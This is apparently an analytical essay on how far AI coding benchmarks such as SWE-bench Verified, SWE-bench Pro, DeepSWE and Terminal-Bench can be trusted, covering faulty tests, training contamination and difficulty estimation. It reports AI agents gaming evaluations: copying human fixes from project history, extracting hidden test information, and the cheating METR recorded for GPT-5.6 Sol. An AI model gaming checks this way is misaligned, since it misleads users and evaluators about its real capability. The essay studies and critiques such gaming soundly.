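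The same equation shows that broken tasks alone cannot account for the rise in scores. For the earlier score of 23.3%, $s$ can be at most 33%, so the pass rate on sound tasks rose by at least 39 percentage points in eight months, whatever happened on the broken ones. Leaked solutions could have helped on sound tasks too, however.

Anyone with a list of the broken tasks could compute $s$ directly, without these bounds. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its finding but not its label for each task. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail covering what reviewers found, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did about leaks, and how agents score on any cleaner subset. He wants the same for the laboratories' private benchmarks.

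### Wrong patches that pass

Wrong patches that pass the tests take more work to find than unfair failures, because a pass produces no error message to investigate. The usual method is to write more tests and see which of the passing patches fail them.

SWE-bench tests a patch using only the test files that the human pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) began by running each project's other test files on the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the resolution rates by 4.5 points.

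They then had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write tests to expose differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the gold patch. These tests revealed a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. Because a patch can behave differently and still be correct, the researchers examined 77 of these cases by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. From both checks, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong and that scores are about six points too high.

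One of the wrong patches is again for SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the point had none. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed coordinates that really are imaginary. The benchmark's tests didn't include such a case.

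In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method. GPT-4o wrote the tests, and two of the researchers reviewed every disagreement with the gold patch. The study found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the original benchmark. In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a function had to handle missing values, but the only test had missing values in both inputs. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed, so its patch failed when only one input had missing values.

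Yu and colleagues also found bugs in the parser that reads the test log. It sometimes read a comment as a test name, and it mishandled results that ran over two lines. Fixing these bugs exposed 79 more wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified. Across the two benchmarks, the new tests and the corrected parser together turned 345 passes into failures.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, gives a much larger estimate. The researchers collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. GPT-5 then wrote new tests in two stages. In the first, the researchers traced which lines of code depend on the gold patch and asked for tests that run those lines. In the second, GPT-5 wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed the test suite. Three models voted on whether each patch was wrong, and GPT-5 wrote tests to catch the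 ones they judged wrong.

The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%, and the average agent's score fell by 14.56 points. The leader, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. If the new tests are right, 37.8% of all its attempts were wrong, and the original tests passed wrong patches in 16.6% of all attempts. That puts $b$ at about 0.44 (16.6/37.8) for that agent, meaning the original tests rejected only a little more than half of its wrong patches. The same calculation with Wang and colleagues' estimates for older agents gives about 0.13. The rate may be higher here because better agents make subtler mistakes, but the later study also searched harder for mistakes, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

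The SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that their new tests for 53 of them wrongly required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected those tests before computing the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches and an average loss of 11.22 points, so nearly a quarter of the rejections depend on tests that were faulty at first.

Their main example is also debatable. A Django issue asks for a change in how the framework passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches do not. The original test uses only a text password, but the new one uses a number, and those 25 patches fail it. The failure matters because someone might well put a numeric password in a settings file. But the issue asked for a change in how Django starts the other program, so a strict reviewer could object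 that the new test checks an unstated requirement, which OpenAI calls a wide test, and tests that lower $b$ can easily lower $a$ as well in this way.

When the SWE-ABS researchers applied the older UTBoost tests to the same 11,041 patches, those tests rejected only 105, or about 1%. So the three sets of tests put the share of wrong patches among passes at about 1%, 11% and 20%. The first is far too low, because it comes from stronger tests on just ten tasks. The last may be somewhat too high. Something between 10% and 20% looks reasonable for strong agents on SWE-bench Verified, if "wrong" means wrong behaviour. (Maintainers, who also care about style and upkeep, would turn away about half of the passing patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.)

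Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the same method lowered scores by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, even though the best agent in the study had resolved only 45.89% of Pro.

### An audit by a competitor

Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE, tried to measure how often a benchmark's tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company drew 30 tasks at random from each of SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Measured against those judgments, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

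Datacurve has an interest in this result because it sells one benchmark by comparing it with the other. Its judge is a language model, which can also make mistakes. If a bad test rejects nearly every patch for its task, the 900 runs on 30 tasks are closer to 30 independent observations than to 900, and the 24% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

The error model gives another reason to be careful with Datacurve's figures, which are 0.76 and 0.085 when read as values of $a$ and $b$. Since $p$ can never exceed the larger of the two, no agent with those values could expect to score above 76% on SWE-bench Pro, but one agent has scored 80.3%. The figures may be about right as averages over Datacurve's ten configurations in that sample, but they can't hold for every agent on the whole benchmark.

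Still, OpenAI's audit, which used different methods, also found that the tests reject good patches more often than they accept bad ones. OpenAI has no stake in Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, but it is not disinterested either, because its GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 12 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, when *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* described the benchmark.

DeepSWE's design removes one cause of unfair failures. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's hand-written tests check observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. One task asks the agent to extend a small programming language called ABS so that `value[start:end:step]` picks out every second or third item of a list. A test can run a few lines of ABS and check the output, whatever the agent named its functions. SWE-bench's tests often can't do this because they were written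 to fit code that already existed.

Writing tests this way doesn't guarantee that they cover enough cases, and the evidence that DeepSWE's tests do comes from Datacurve itself. Epoch AI also takes its DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard.

### When even the gold patch fails

Even when the tests and problem statement are sound, a correct patch can fail because the test environment lacks a library or has too little memory. The simplest check on a benchmark is therefore to submit the gold patches and see whether they pass.

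The Centre for Software Excellence, a software research group, tested the gold patches for several benchmarks. On its first attempt with SWE-bench Verified, 454 of the 500 gold patches passed. Downloading the official software images again raised this to 481, and moving off the company's network raised it further. In ten runs in that cleaner setting, 491 gold patches passed every time, two passed nine times, and seven never passed, for an average of 98.56%. The shortfall of 1.44 points is about as large as the gaps of one or two points between leading agents.

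FeatBench was in much worse condition. In each of its 156 tasks, an agent adds a feature to a Python project. Across five runs with the released software, an average of 37.31% of the gold patches passed. About a third of the tasks came from one project, Conan, and failed in every run, apparently because of a faulty build configuration.

The researchers installed missing components, gave more memory to tasks that needed it, isolated tests that interfered with each other, and moved the benchmark to a more robust test runner. On the same 156 tasks, the gold patches then passed 95.19% of the time. Removing one task and a few unstable tests raised the pass rate to 99.81%.

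The repairs also raised agents' scores, without any improvement in the model. GPT-5 resolved 21.8% of the tasks before the repairs and 41.03% after a first round of them, when the gold patches were passing 83.33% of the time. If broken machinery affects tasks at random and wrong patches never pass, dividing each score by the gold patches' pass rate at the time gives a rough estimate of $c$, which is 58% before the repairs and 49% after. The estimates still differ, perhaps because the tasks that worked from the start were easier, but they are much closer together than the raw scores.

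The Centre recommends that benchmark designers run two checks before they test any model, one with the gold patches, which should all pass, and one with empty patches, which should all fail. Both take little effort and, as FeatBench shows, are worth doing. But they don't cover the harder cases, which are correct patches that look different from the maintainer's and wrong patches that nearly work. The gold patch for pylint-4551 passes because it contains the function that the tests import, but a correct patch without that function would fail. Tests that reject an empty patch, the easiest wrong answer to catch, can still accept a more plausible one.

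### Whether rankings survive

Brand and Denain (2025) defended the benchmark's quality in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an Epoch AI report that came out before either OpenAI audit. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. They reached a total of 10% by assuming similar faults in tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved, and settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

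OpenAI's 82 tasks amount to 16.4%, well above that range. The choice of tasks doesn't obviously explain the gap. Brand and Denain sampled tasks that nobody solves, which should have more faults than OpenAI's sample of tasks that one model solves some of the time. Yet they found faults in 35% of their sample, while OpenAI found them in 59.4% of its own. Brand and Denain weren't lenient either. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions negative hours and its tests also try negative minutes. More likely, OpenAI's six or more reviewers per task noticed more than the two authors did. OpenAI put far more work into its figure, which is probably the better one, although outsiders can't check it without the labels. Neither figure is much help in estimating how many wrong patches pass, and Brand and Denain acknowledge that such patches may inflate scores.

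A different defence grants the errors and denies that they matter for comparisons. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two agents with true shares $c_1$ and $c_2$, the difference between their scores is

$$p_1 - p_2 = (a - b)(c_1 - c_2).$$

As long as correct patches pass more often than wrong ones, the better agent still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. If no agent's patch passes on 82 of 500 tasks, a ten-point lead on the other tasks becomes an 8.4-point lead overall. There is some evidence for this view, since the UTBoost tests changed the ranking of the top 30 agents very little. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98, where 1 would mean no change.

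With the stronger SWE-ABS tests, the correlation was 0.82, or 0.86 without the 53 disputed tasks. The top five agents had originally scored within 2.4 points of each other, and they lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points, so the amount by which weak tests had inflated their scores varied more than the scores themselves. Even small changes can reorder agents with close scores, however. The UTBoost tests lowered the average agent's score by only 0.7 points but changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents. A correlation above 0.8 means that the broad order from strong to weak mostly survives, but the order among the leaders, which launch announcements emphasize, does not.

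Errors also differ between teams that run the same benchmark on different machines. GPT-5 scored 29.94% on FeatBench in the benchmark's original paper, lower when the Centre for Software Excellence first ran it, and higher after the repairs. Someone who compared the lowest of these scores with another model's score from a working set-up would mistake a build problem for a difference in skill.

The argument is weaker still near the top of the scale. An agent that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified fails about 95 tasks, and if it hasn't passed any of the 82 flawed tasks, only about 13 of its failures are on other tasks. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. Because agents differ in how well they guess or remember unstated details, the assumption of a common $a$ is least safe among the top agents, whose scores are closest.

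A company deciding whether to merge an agent's patches without review, for example, needs to know how often a passing patch is correct, which is $ac/p$, rather than how the agent ranks. In the opening example, that share is about 98% for agent A and 90% for agent B, even though B has the higher score.

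## How scores can rise without the capability

Faulty tests are not the only problem. Developers try to raise their scores, and their models also absorb a great deal of public code in training, so a score can rise while the agent gets no better at engineering. There are four main ways this happens:

- the model learned the tasks or their solutions in training;
- the agent finds a solution in its environment during the run;
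- the agent satisfies the tests without doing the task;
- a developer fits the scaffold or the model to one benchmark, and the improvement doesn't carry over to other work.

### Solutions in the training data

Contamination can raise scores without any intent to cheat. SWE-bench's tasks come from popular Python projects whose fixes, discussions and release notes are public, and companies train their models on large amounts of public code. A model's training data will include many of the gold patches unless the company filters them out.

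OpenAI first saw signs of this in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter and dated it to around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It inferred that the codebase might predate the change and predicted that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour, so it added the parameter.

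GPT-5.2 could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, because Django's release notes describe the parameter. A human developer who had read the notes might have made the same guess. Wherever the model learned it, the knowledge helps with old Django tasks but not with a company's private code.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away itself. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes.

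OpenAI published one example for each model, and Gemini's is the most convincing. The prompt gave only the task's ID, django-11099, and Gemini described the bug and produced the fix, including the file and line numbers, which nobody could guess from an ID.

GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title, which said that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right function and the exact condition that the fix adds, including a check for a missing password, which wasn't in the hint. Its patch doesn't match the gold patch exactly, although OpenAI says it does. GPT-5.2 put the new lines before the code that looks for the username under another field name, so its version would reject a valid login that supplied, for example, an e-mail address in an e-mail field.

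Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. But the human fix deletes those lines, so every agent receives them in the codebase at the start of the task. The quotation shows that the model had memorised some of Astropy's source code, which is less useful than memorising the fix. In the *Confident and Wrong* experiments, the related model Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed what appears to be the same task in all five runs.

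A model may recall something about a task when questioned and still fail to solve it, or recall the whole fix for a task it could have solved anyway. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks drew a strong response, and even that number wouldn't show how many points of a score are due to memory. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points. Memory may have contributed less than that if GPT-5.2 guessed some of the missing details, or more if memory also helped on ordinary tasks.

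A better estimate would compare a model's results on tasks it had seen with its results on equally hard tasks it hadn't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did something similar with HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short Python exercises. The study found a performance gap of 32% to 62.5% between the exercises most similar to the training data and those least similar. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty, because exercises that resemble a lot of existing code are probably also easier.

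OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged contamination. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI mentioned evidence of memorisation beside the SWE-bench Pro score in its launch post for GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic said in its post for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench benchmarks. However, OpenAI's probe found that contamination was rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

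Accidental contamination is mostly regressional Goodhart, because choosing the highest-scoring model tends to select one with more exposure to the test tasks. It becomes extremal Goodhart near the top of a benchmark, where the unsolved tasks depend on unstated details. If a company deliberately trained on the test tasks to impress buyers, that would be adversarial Goodhart.

### Answers in the environment

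An agent can also copy a solution that its model never memorised. VentureBeat reports that the software environments for SWE-bench Pro included each project's full history, including the human-written fix. Some agents found the fix and used it.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its well-known Coding Agent Index in May 2026 with a version of SWE-bench Pro as one of three benchmarks. It replaced that benchmark with DeepSWE in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. DeepSWE's tasks are newly written, so agents have no earlier human fix to find.

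After the switch, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. If the index weighted its three benchmarks equally then, as it does now, replacing the 31 with a 64 would account for the whole 11-point rise.

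Removing copying may not fully explain the new order, because DeepSWE also has different tasks and tests. Copying by other agents could have lowered Codex's rank but not its score, so its score of 31 must have some other cause, perhaps tests that rejected correct patches. To measure the effect of copying, someone would have to run the same agents on the same SWE-bench Pro tasks with and without access to the fixes.

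Other benchmark designers have since tightened their environments. In *DeepSWE v1.1*, Datacurve deletes the later project history before the agent starts and grades the patch in a separate, clean environment.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, as updated in November 2026, calls it reward hacking when an attempt passes without demonstrating the capability the task measures, and gives that attempt a zero. On Terminal-Bench, a language model checks the full trajectory of every passing attempt for reward hacking. Agents may install packages and read documentation. An agent that looks for a published solution, finds none and then works out the answer also keeps its score.

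Such a review is better at catching fetched answers than remembered ones, because remembering leaves no command in the trajectory. The rules do cover one sign of memory, when the agent gives a graded value it never computed.

Copying fits adversarial Goodhart, since training rewards an agent for passing while the benchmark's designers want it to work out a fix itself. The agent may not have broken any rule it was given, and outside a benchmark, an engineer who finds an existing fix for a bug should use it. But copying makes a benchmark score misleading, because people use the score to predict how the agent will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

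### Passing without doing the task

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered a more general form of the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In some attempts, the model extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

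The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They differ so much because much of the cheating affected long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere. Counting those attempts as successes puts the crossing far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

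Someone who wants to delegate work would probably choose METR's usual rule, since a user who asks for a program gains nothing from an agent that tricks the grader. The rule may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the shortcut had been unavailable. Dropping the cheating attempts is safe only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, which seems unlikely. Any cheating that METR missed inflates all three estimates.

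METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate partly reflects the test's design. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based that on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. (OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

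Those other benchmarks may have the same weakness. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 88.0%, and that OpenAI admits in its documentation to cases of cheating on tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so each is worth about 1.1 points, and cheating on a single task could account for the whole lead. This is adversarial Goodhart again, but removing published fixes wouldn't prevent it, because the agent exploits the grading.

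### Fitting a scaffold or model to one benchmark

Developers can also raise a score by improving what a particular benchmark rewards. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes a scaffold in which a supervising agent has other agents write a design document before they write code. The developer started with a few Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that Codex with GPT-5.5 had failed, and found that the design step helped. The scaffold later reached 94% on the benchmark, and jumploops then discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. The account doesn't show how much of the 94% came from better planning, from adjustments that suited those tasks, or from cheating.

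Rerunning only the failed tasks can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 20 tasks, and it fails ten. The developer makes a change that has no effect and reruns only those ten. About five will now pass, and if the developer adds them to the original ten, the score rises from 50% to about 75%. Rerunning all 20 would again give about 50%. This is regressional Goodhart, because the developer is selecting for luck. A change that does help, but only with that benchmark's projects or tools, is causal Goodhart.

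A company can do the same to a model by training it on more tasks in a benchmark's format. Outsiders can test the model on other public benchmarks, but they can't check a score on a private one. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal benchmark Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about which tasks the benchmark contains or how they were checked.

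### Are rising scores mostly an artefact?

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it said that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability and were increasingly due to exposure to the benchmark during training. This could be true of the most recent gains. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that looked almost impossible, which could account for the whole rise. But the earlier model may have passed some of those 31 too, and OpenAI didn't measure how much of the rise came from exposure.

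The evidence fits poorly with the stronger claim that rising coding scores in general are mostly an artefact. If that were true, newer models should do little better than older ones on tasks that neither has seen. When Datacurve launched DeepSWE in May 2026, GPT-5.5 resolved 70% of its newly written tasks and GPT-5.4 resolved 56%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large on 113 tasks, and neither model could have memorised solutions that weren't yet public. The comparison can't rule out that GPT-5.5 was only better at passing hidden tests, and the figures are again Datacurve's own.

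In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update added much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. So the gains extend to new and longer tasks, but they may be largest where a program can check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

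In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) tested whether the resulting gains carry over to benchmarks the model didn't train on. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts for their employer, Surge AI. Of these, 1,000 involved changing real codebases and 700 involved working at a command line. The researchers checked that none of the tasks overlapped with the test benchmarks.

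For the codebase tasks, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any pass-to-pass test fails,} \\ \text{share of fail-to-pass tests passed} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that passed three of 12 fail-to-pass tests earned a reward of 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but made a previously passing test fail earned 0. Partial credit matters because training compares eight attempts at the same task, and they provide no training signal if they all earn the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward and a 10% chance of success per attempt, all eight would earn the same reward $0.9^8 + 0.1^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time.

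Scores rose on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 points |
| DeepSWE | mini-SWE-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-SWE-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
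| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Most of these results are weak individually. Three of the intervals include zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, which asks agents to build complete systems, comes from completing five of 20 tasks instead of one. The combined result is much stronger, with an estimated overall gain of 7.0 points and an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. For this estimate, Mehta and colleagues counted Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one benchmark because the later version revises the earlier one. The trained model also took fewer steps on the two benchmarks where they counted steps. On DeepSWE, the median fell from 150 steps to 98.

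Memorisation is unlikely to explain the study's gains. Anything the base model had memorised was already there before the extra training, and the new tasks didn't contain the benchmarks' solutions. Training might have made the model better at using what it remembered, but that would matter mainly on older benchmarks. Scores rose by 7.6 to 20.0 points on the four benchmarks released after Surge AI had collected its tasks.

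The gains also extend beyond one benchmark, but there is less evidence that they carry over to other scaffolds. Training used a simple loop modelled on mini-SWE-agent, so only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon tested the model in an unfamiliar scaffold. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and the "before" score for Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from Artificial Analysis rather than the researchers' own runs. The source matters because scores for the same model can differ. On DeepSWE, the researchers measured the base model at 26.5%, but their main comparison used the public leaderboard's 31.0%.

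Training seems to have made the model more thorough. In its failed runs on DeepSWE, the base model typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. In one task with 20 listed requirements, the base model wrote two functions correctly but attached them to the wrong part of the program, passing 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. Because a resolution rate gives no partial credit, a modest improvement in thoroughness can look like a large jump in ability.

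Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge about programming. That is plausible, but the cases they describe come from tasks that the base model failed and the trained model passed, so they can't show what new mistakes the training introduced. The researchers also cite work by Yue and colleagues on reasoning tasks, which argues that reinforcement learning mostly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already produce sometimes. In that case, training would improve the model's consistency more than it would widen the range of problems the model can solve. Users would still benefit from an agent that finishes the job more often.

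The study is less able to rule out that scores rose because of a general skill at passing hidden checks. The training and all six benchmarks used automated checks that the agent couldn't see. A model that learned to work through detailed specifications and anticipate such checks would improve on all six benchmarks, but it might not improve at handling vague requests or writing code that maintainers find easy to read. Mehta and colleagues also describe no systematic check for copied answers, even though agents had open internet access in Terminal-Bench 3 and 4. Surge AI has an interest in showing that its tasks make good training data, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

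## What makes a task difficult

An agent's score also depends on how hard its tasks are. A resolution rate counts every task equally, although one may take an engineer ten minutes and another an afternoon. To separate an agent's ability from task difficulty, researchers need a measure of difficulty. Most have used the size of the gold patch, people's estimates of how long the fix would take, or the share of agents that fail.

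### Patch size, human time and failure rates

Patch size, the number of changed lines, is the easiest factor to measure. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, agents tend to resolve tasks with larger patches less often, with a moderate correlation of −0.38 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). But the line count doesn't measure the work of finding the right lines and deciding what to put there. It can also include lines that need little engineering. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) reports that comments and built-in documentation make up 33.8% of the lines in the gold patches of the FeatureBench benchmark.

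For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's reviewers estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase. Brand and Denain report that 39% of the tasks were estimated at under 15 minutes and 52% at 15 minutes to an hour. Tasks with longer estimates tend to have larger gold patches, which change an average of 5 lines in the shortest category, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour category.

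Some of these estimates are badly off. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks labelled under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to measure the bias, and these engineers may have known the codebases less well than the engineers the label is meant for. Even an accurate estimate of how long a person needs to fix a bug would not account for a test that checks for a detail missing from the task description, or for a model that learned the codebase in training.

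The share of agents that fail a task directly measures how hard the task is for agents, but it depends on which agents a researcher includes. Mehtiyev and Assunção took their trajectories from submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and their 19 agents combine eight scaffolds with 14 models. Of the 500 tasks, 55 were solved by none of the agents, 29 by all of them, and 416 by only some.

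The weakest agent, SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, resolved only 15.1% of the tasks, so the always-solved group could contain at most about 75, however easy the rest were for the other agents. A task can also land in the never-solved group by chance. If each of 19 agents had a 10% chance of solving a task in its single run, all 19 would fail $0.9^{19} \approx 14\%$ of the time. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that a different set of agents would change the categories.

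If researchers call a task hard because these 19 agents failed it, they can't use its difficulty to explain why the same agents failed. They need to judge difficulty from other agents' results, or from features of the task that they can measure without running any agent.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of results. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied it to four coding benchmarks. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, agent $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and

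$$P(\text{agent } i \text{ resolves task } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the agent's ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures.

The model helps most when agents have attempted different tasks. Suppose two tasks each have a 50% failure rate, but the agents that tried the first have an ability of −1 and those that tried the second have an ability of 2. The model then estimates difficulties of −1 and 2, even though the failure rates are equal. The two groups must have some tasks or agents in common. Otherwise, nobody can tell weak agents with easy tasks from strong agents with hard ones, because adding the same number to every ability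 and difficulty in a group doesn't change the model's predictions.

When every agent attempts every task, as almost happened in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the Rasch model ranks tasks in the same order as the share of agents that fail. It can't rank the 55 tasks that no agent solved against each other. Raising the estimated difficulty of such a task always improves the model's fit to the results, so the best estimate is infinite unless the researcher adds an assumption about how difficulties are distributed, as Ge and colleagues do.

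Ge and colleagues also trained a program to predict a task's difficulty from its issue, gold patch, tests and codebase. On all four benchmarks, its predictions of results on unseen tasks were more accurate than predictions based on each agent's average success rate. Such predictions could save benchmark designers money, since running one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) presents a related method that estimates an agent's score on a full benchmark from a small selection of tasks.

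These estimates measure how hard a task is to pass, whatever the reason. If a test rejects correct patches, agents fail and the task gets a high $\beta$. A program trained on those values will learn to predict both faulty tests and difficult engineering.

### Small fixes that no agent found

Twelve of the 55 never-solved tasks have gold patches that change at most ten lines in a single file. OpenAI's reviewers put four of them in the shortest time category and eight in the next one. Mehtiyev and Assunção say people considered these tasks easy, but "fairly easy" would be more accurate. It is still surprising that all 19 agents failed them.

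To find out why, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 never-solved tasks with 25 always-solved tasks that have equally small patches, using 90 features of the patches, tests, issues and projects. The patches hardly differ, averaging 4.75 changed lines for the never-solved tasks and 3.76 for the always-solved ones. Five features differ significantly at the 5% level, and four of those concern the tests. For example, the never-solved tasks average 2.42 fail-to-pass tests and the always-solved tasks 1.24. The fifth feature is whether the issue includes code that reproduces the bug. 67% of the never-solved tasks' issues do, compared with 24% of the others, which is odd because such code should make a bug easier to fix.

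With 90 comparisons, chance alone would produce four or five such differences. It would rarely produce three with p-values of 0.003 or less, as the three strongest have here. However, those three all measure much the same thing, the extent of the tests. The differences in the tests are not significant among patches of up to five lines, but that group includes only six never-solved tasks, too few for a useful comparison.

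Mehtiyev and Assunção then read the best agents' trajectories and compared their patches with the human-written gold patches. In all 12 tasks, the best agent found the file that the gold patch changes, and in 10 it edited that file.

The main example is matplotlib-23476. On high-resolution screens, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting and stores the original value separately. When a user saved the figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects in files, the file contained the doubled value. Matplotlib doubled the setting again on loading, so it went from 200 to 400 to 800 as the user saved and reloaded the figure. The three-line human fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent spent 61 steps on the task and identified the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files that handle display.

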